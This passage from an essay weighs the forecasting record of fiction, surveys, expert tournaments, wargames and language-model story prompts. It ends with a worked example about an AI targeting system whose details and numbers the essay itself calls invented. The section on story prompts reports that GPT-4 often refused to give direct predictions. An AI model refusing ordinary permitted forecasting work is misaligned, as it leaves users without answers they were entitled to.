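| The same, end of 2025 | Not used here | 88% | 81% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | Not asked | About $20 billion |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Not used here | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

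The survey did better than the story on the coding test. Its median implied a gain of about 16 points over the best score at the end of 2024, and the actual gain was about nine. The story's figure for the summer was more than ten points too high, and the best model still had not reached it by the end of the year.

The story forecast revenue more accurately than the survey, with a figure 10% too low rather than 47%. However, it was written several months later, and the survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the survey's error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, well below the final total of about $30 billion. The survey's question was also harder, because it covered the combined revenue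 of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while the story's $18 billion covered only the leading company. OpenAI accounted for about $20 billion of the final total, so Anthropic and xAI must have brought in about $10 billion between them. A year earlier, Anthropic's revenue had been $0.9 billion.

Each method won on one question, but that can't show which is better, because two equally good forecasters would split two questions half the time. The methods also weren't independent, since the story's numbers and many of the survey answers came largely from extending trends. *AI 2027*'s authors use both methods. They write in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that they found it useful to register their 2025 forecasts in the survey, and they helped write the next one.

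Both groups also overestimated public attention to AI. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* made the same mistake about 2026, as its writers later found. People in the AI safety community seem to share this error, whether they write scenarios or answer surveys.

The survey also included probabilities, which the story's plot did not. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three related questions are not enough to judge anyone's forecasting skill.

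### Dated predictions without a plot

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

The State of AI Report's hit rate looks only a little better than Asimov's and Clarke's, but the science fiction writers were predicting at least 30 years ahead. The State of AI Report also tries to choose unlikely events, such as the failure of a particular takeover, so its predictions could show a good deal of skill even with a low hit rate. Nobody can tell how much skill without probabilities or base rates.

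The State of AI Report's results by subject are more useful for judging fiction. In a July 2026 count that gave half credit for partial hits, its predictions about the AI industry scored 75%, those about research 63%, and those about geopolitics 38%. Only four predictions were about geopolitics, however, and the six about policy scored 67%. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) lists as a success the prediction that global AI governance would make limited progress beyond voluntary commitments. As with the novels, predicting that governments would do little was safer than predicting what they would do.

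*Ghost Fleet* and *AI 2027* also predicted technical trends better than government actions. If analysts who don't write fiction have the same trouble predicting governments, the story form probably isn't the main cause.

The State of AI Report says its failed predictions were usually too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this prediction wrong in 2019, although chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022. The report defends its strict deadline by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". A novelist who had described the same dispute without giving a year would now be credited with foresight, because there would have been no deadline to miss.

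### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In 2022, a tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that came due first.

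Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three on other AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. A novelist whose story had AI winning gold in 2025 would have been closer than nearly all of them, but could not have shown in 2022 that the idea deserved a probability above 2.3%.

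Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

Extending a trend is hard to beat on average because most trends continue for a while, but it can't predict when a trend will turn. GPPi calls the method "banal and often unhelpful", and gives the example of textbook graphs that made endless population growth look inevitable. Stories could help by suggesting where a trend might turn, provided somebody then checks how likely the turn is.

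Superforecasters have done much better on geopolitics. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran four large tournaments for five university teams, according to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The questions covered subjects such as changes of leader, negotiations and pandemics. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, easily beat the other universities. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock as saying that the team also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 or 30%. A lead of 25% would mean, for example, a Brier score of 0.15 where the analysts scored 0.20.

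No set of war novels has anything like this record. But the same habit may explain both the success on geopolitics and the failure on AI. Good forecasters start from how often things happen and expect most situations to last, which works well for leaders and treaties and badly for a technology that is improving fast. In a 2026 tournament that compared professional forecasters with AI programs, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as "no", according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. (The professionals finished slightly ahead of the ten best programs, by a margin that could easily have been luck. A year earlier they had won comfortably.)

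One of the tournament questions that resolved as "yes" was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026. None of the six works of fiction compared with recent events had anything like this dispute. However, the question's wording suggests that whoever wrote it already knew a designation was possible. Forecasters can estimate the probability of a surprising event only after somebody has thought of it, and fiction's defenders say the purpose of stories is to help people think of such events.

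### Wargames and opponents who choose

In a wargame, players take different sides and choose their own moves, and an umpire or a set of rules decides the results. A novelist chooses every side's moves, so the enemy can make the mistakes the plot requires. Similarly, the Argentine generals who occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982 had a plan for their own side but, as *Role Playing* (2020) points out, did not predict how Britain would respond.

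Nobody seems to have scored the forecasts of a novel and a wargame about the same conflict. The nearest experiment, reported in *Role Thinking*, compared people who imagined each side's thinking, as a novelist does, with people who acted out the sides against each other. In the first group, 27 postgraduate students at a naval school and 103 less experienced students read about real conflicts, thought about how each party would see the situation, and forecast its decision. Other students role-played the interactions between the people involved, and the researchers treated each group's decision as a forecast.

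The table adds three other methods from related experiments. In structured analogies, a forecaster lists similar past conflicts and bases the forecast on their outcomes. In unaided judgement, people read the description and answer.

| Method | Correct forecasts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% | *Role Thinking* |
| Imagining each side, naval students | 31% | *Role Thinking* |
| Imagining each side, other students | 33% | *Role Thinking* |
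| Unaided judgement, students | 32% | Green |
| Game theorists | 31% | Green |
| Structured analogies | 45% | *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* |
| Role players who interact | 60–62% | *Role Thinking*, Green |

The second set of figures comes from Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), which used eight conflicts. The result for analogies comes from the thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. The sets of conflicts overlap but aren't identical, so small differences mean little. The gap in accuracy between thinking about an opponent and facing one is large, though. J. Scott Armstrong, who worked on this research, told Knowledge at Wharton that in decades of forecasting work he had never seen a method produce such large improvements.

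The naval students did barely better than chance, even though they had professional knowledge and thought about both sides, as many war novelists do. This is a serious problem for novels as forecasts of decisions. However, the students weren't writing stories, and a novelist who spends two years writing a character may understand that character's choices better than a student does in an hour.

There are also reasons to doubt that the 60% figure would hold in a war. Some of the conflicts were ordinary disputes, such as one between unions and employers. *Role Play Works* explains that forecasters in one set of tests chose the most likely decision from a list, so somebody had already thought of the right answer. The researchers who promoted the method also ran most of these tests.

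Military wargames have at least one notable success. *Role Playing* recounts that senior American officers used role play to test the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better overall. The president and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. This is a single case, and it has the same selection problem as a famous novel, because accurate forecasts are more likely to be remembered. It also shows that an accurate forecast can have no influence on a decision.

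Wargames share several of fiction's weaknesses. The designer chooses the crisis, and someone has to decide how well each weapon works. An umpire who believes that hackers always get in will produce the same implausibly effective cyberattacks that Jacobsen found in the novels. A single game also follows a single path, and players who lose a fleet in it will remember the loss vividly. The great advantage of wargames is that they are easy to repeat. If the blue side backs down in seven games out of ten, the organisers have at least a rough frequency for that outcome, which a novel can't provide because its plot is fixed.

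### Asking a language model for a story

For a short time, fiction seemed to make AI itself a better forecaster. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021 about events in 2022. They either asked directly who would win an Academy Award or asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Their assistants ran each request 100 times in the spring of 2023.

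| Award in 2022 | GPT-4 correct when asked directly | GPT-4 correct in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because most of it came from getting GPT-4 to answer at all. When asked directly, GPT-4 often refused to make a prediction or named several people. For Best Actor, it gave a single name in only 26 of the 100 direct attempts, and 19 of those (73%) were right. The table also tests only five forecasts, since a hundred runs of one question amount to one forecast repeated. The older GPT-3.5 chose the same losing actor for Best Supporting Actor in 83% of its stories.

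Pham and Cunningham had less success with economics. Both models refused to forecast inflation when asked directly. When the story was a speech by Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, the range of GPT-4's figures was usually wide enough to include the true one. When the speaker was an unnamed economist, the figures were mostly wrong. Telling the model about Russia's invasion of Ukraine should have helped, but it made the Powell forecasts worse.

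Later tests have not supported the method. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models real forecasting questions and asked for either a direct probability or a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discuss what they had predicted. The models received the same news summaries in both cases. On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the script. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, the best model when asked directly, worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. On a second set of 130 questions, 10 of the 12 models did worse with the script.

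Lu had to specify in the prompt that the two characters were never wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes wrote a scene in which they sighed over their mistakes. Such a scene is reasonable in a story, but it shows why asking for a script is a poor way to get a forecast. The request steers the model toward writing a good scene, which need not include its best estimate.

Prompts that ask a model to imagine something without writing a full story seem to make little difference to its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models and 100 questions. Asking a model to consider hypothetical scenarios, to imagine that the event had happened and explain why, or to simulate a conversation had no reliable effect. Asking about base rates helped slightly, but only in the simpler of the paper's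 two analyses. All the models in these tests are now old, and a current one might respond differently, but there is no longer much reason to expect that a story will bring out forecasting ability a model doesn't otherwise show.

### Turning stories into probabilities

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021; first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020) proposes combining scenarios with probability estimates. A story can raise a question that nobody was asking, and forecasters can then supply the probabilities that the story lacks. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a complete procedure of this kind for military fiction, so the version below is an illustration in which every detail and number is invented.

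In January 2027 a European defence ministry uses a commercial AI model to help select targets. It wants to know what might stop the system from working during a war.

The ministry first asks three writers, working separately, for stories that contradict each other. In one, the supplier objects to a strike and cuts off access to the model in the middle of a campaign. In another, the model recommends striking a clinic because of an outdated record, and parliament suspends the system. In the third, the system works, the enemy gets better at hiding from it, and the ministry buys more of it. Few novelists write about this third outcome, and it will probably make the dullest story, but most arrangements do continue.

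The staff then test the story's main decisions with role players. One group plays the company's board, another the ministry and another the enemy. If the board cuts off access in only one game out of ten, the writer may have included the quarrel to serve the plot, even though a real company would be unlikely to act that way.

Next, the staff look for early signs that would probably appear before each ending. Before cutting off access, a supplier would probably tighten its terms, and a worried ministry would look for a replacement. Before the disaster at the clinic, an auditor might find old target records. The staff turn each sign into a question that closes on 31 December 2027 and specify the document that will settle it. For example, they ask "Will the supplier publish terms that forbid a military use its terms allowed on 1 January 2027?", which can be scored, because "Will the supplier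 become less cooperative?" is too vague.

People other than the writers should supply the probabilities. The writers have been picturing these events for weeks, and GPPi observes that how plausible a future seems can change rapidly once people describe it in vivid detail. The ministry recruits two panels. One sees only the questions and the relevant base rates, while the other also reads the stories. Each panel's forecast is the median of its members' answers.

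| Question, closing 31 December 2027 | Panel without stories | Panel with stories | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the supplier forbidden a military use it used to allow? | 15% | 30% | Yes |
| Has the ministry signed a contract for a second model? | 50% | 60% | Yes |
| Has the auditor found that over 5% of sampled target records are out of date? | 40% | 55% | No |
| Has parliament or a court suspended the system? | 3% | 12% | No |
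| Has the ministry renewed its contract with the supplier? | 85% | 75% | Yes |
| **Brier score** | **0.231** | **0.206** | |

The panel that read the stories has the better overall score, but only because of the first question. On the other four, the readers did worse, scoring 0.135 against the non-readers' 0.108. Reading the stories raised the panel's estimates for every sign of trouble, which improved its forecasts for the two signs that appeared and worsened them for the rest. The ministry would need several hundred questions, drawn from many different stories, to find out whether the gains outweigh the losses.

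The scores also leave out anything nobody asked about. At the end of the year, the staff should list the disruptions that happened and count how many the questions had covered. If the stories led to questions that an ordinary planning meeting would have missed, they helped the ministry consider more possibilities, even if the readers' probabilities were less accurate.

The first question was useful for another reason, because it can change the forecast of the event the ministry fears. Suppose the panel without stories gave a 4% chance that the supplier would cut off access by the end of 2029. It thought new restrictions would appear in 2027 in 60% of the futures with a cut-off, and in 13% of those without one. The overall chance of new restrictions is then

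0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.13 ≈ 0.149

which is the 15% in the table. Once the restrictions appear, the chance of a cut-off rises to 0.024 ÷ 0.149, or about 16%. That is four times as high as before, but the first story is still much more likely to be wrong than right.

If losing the system in wartime would cost €300 million, the expected loss has risen from €12 million to €48 million. A tested backup that costs €20 million and would prevent the whole loss was not worth buying in January, but it is now. A reader persuaded by the story alone might have bought the backup a year too early, but an analyst who saw only the 4% estimate might never have thought to watch the supplier's terms.

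Somebody still has to act on the new probability. GPPi cites research by Christoph Meyer and colleagues at King's College London, who found that warnings succeed more often when decision-makers trust the person giving them and hear a concrete way to prevent the harm. The staff should therefore give the minister a price for the backup along with the probability, and preferably agree in January on what to do if the supplier changes its terms.
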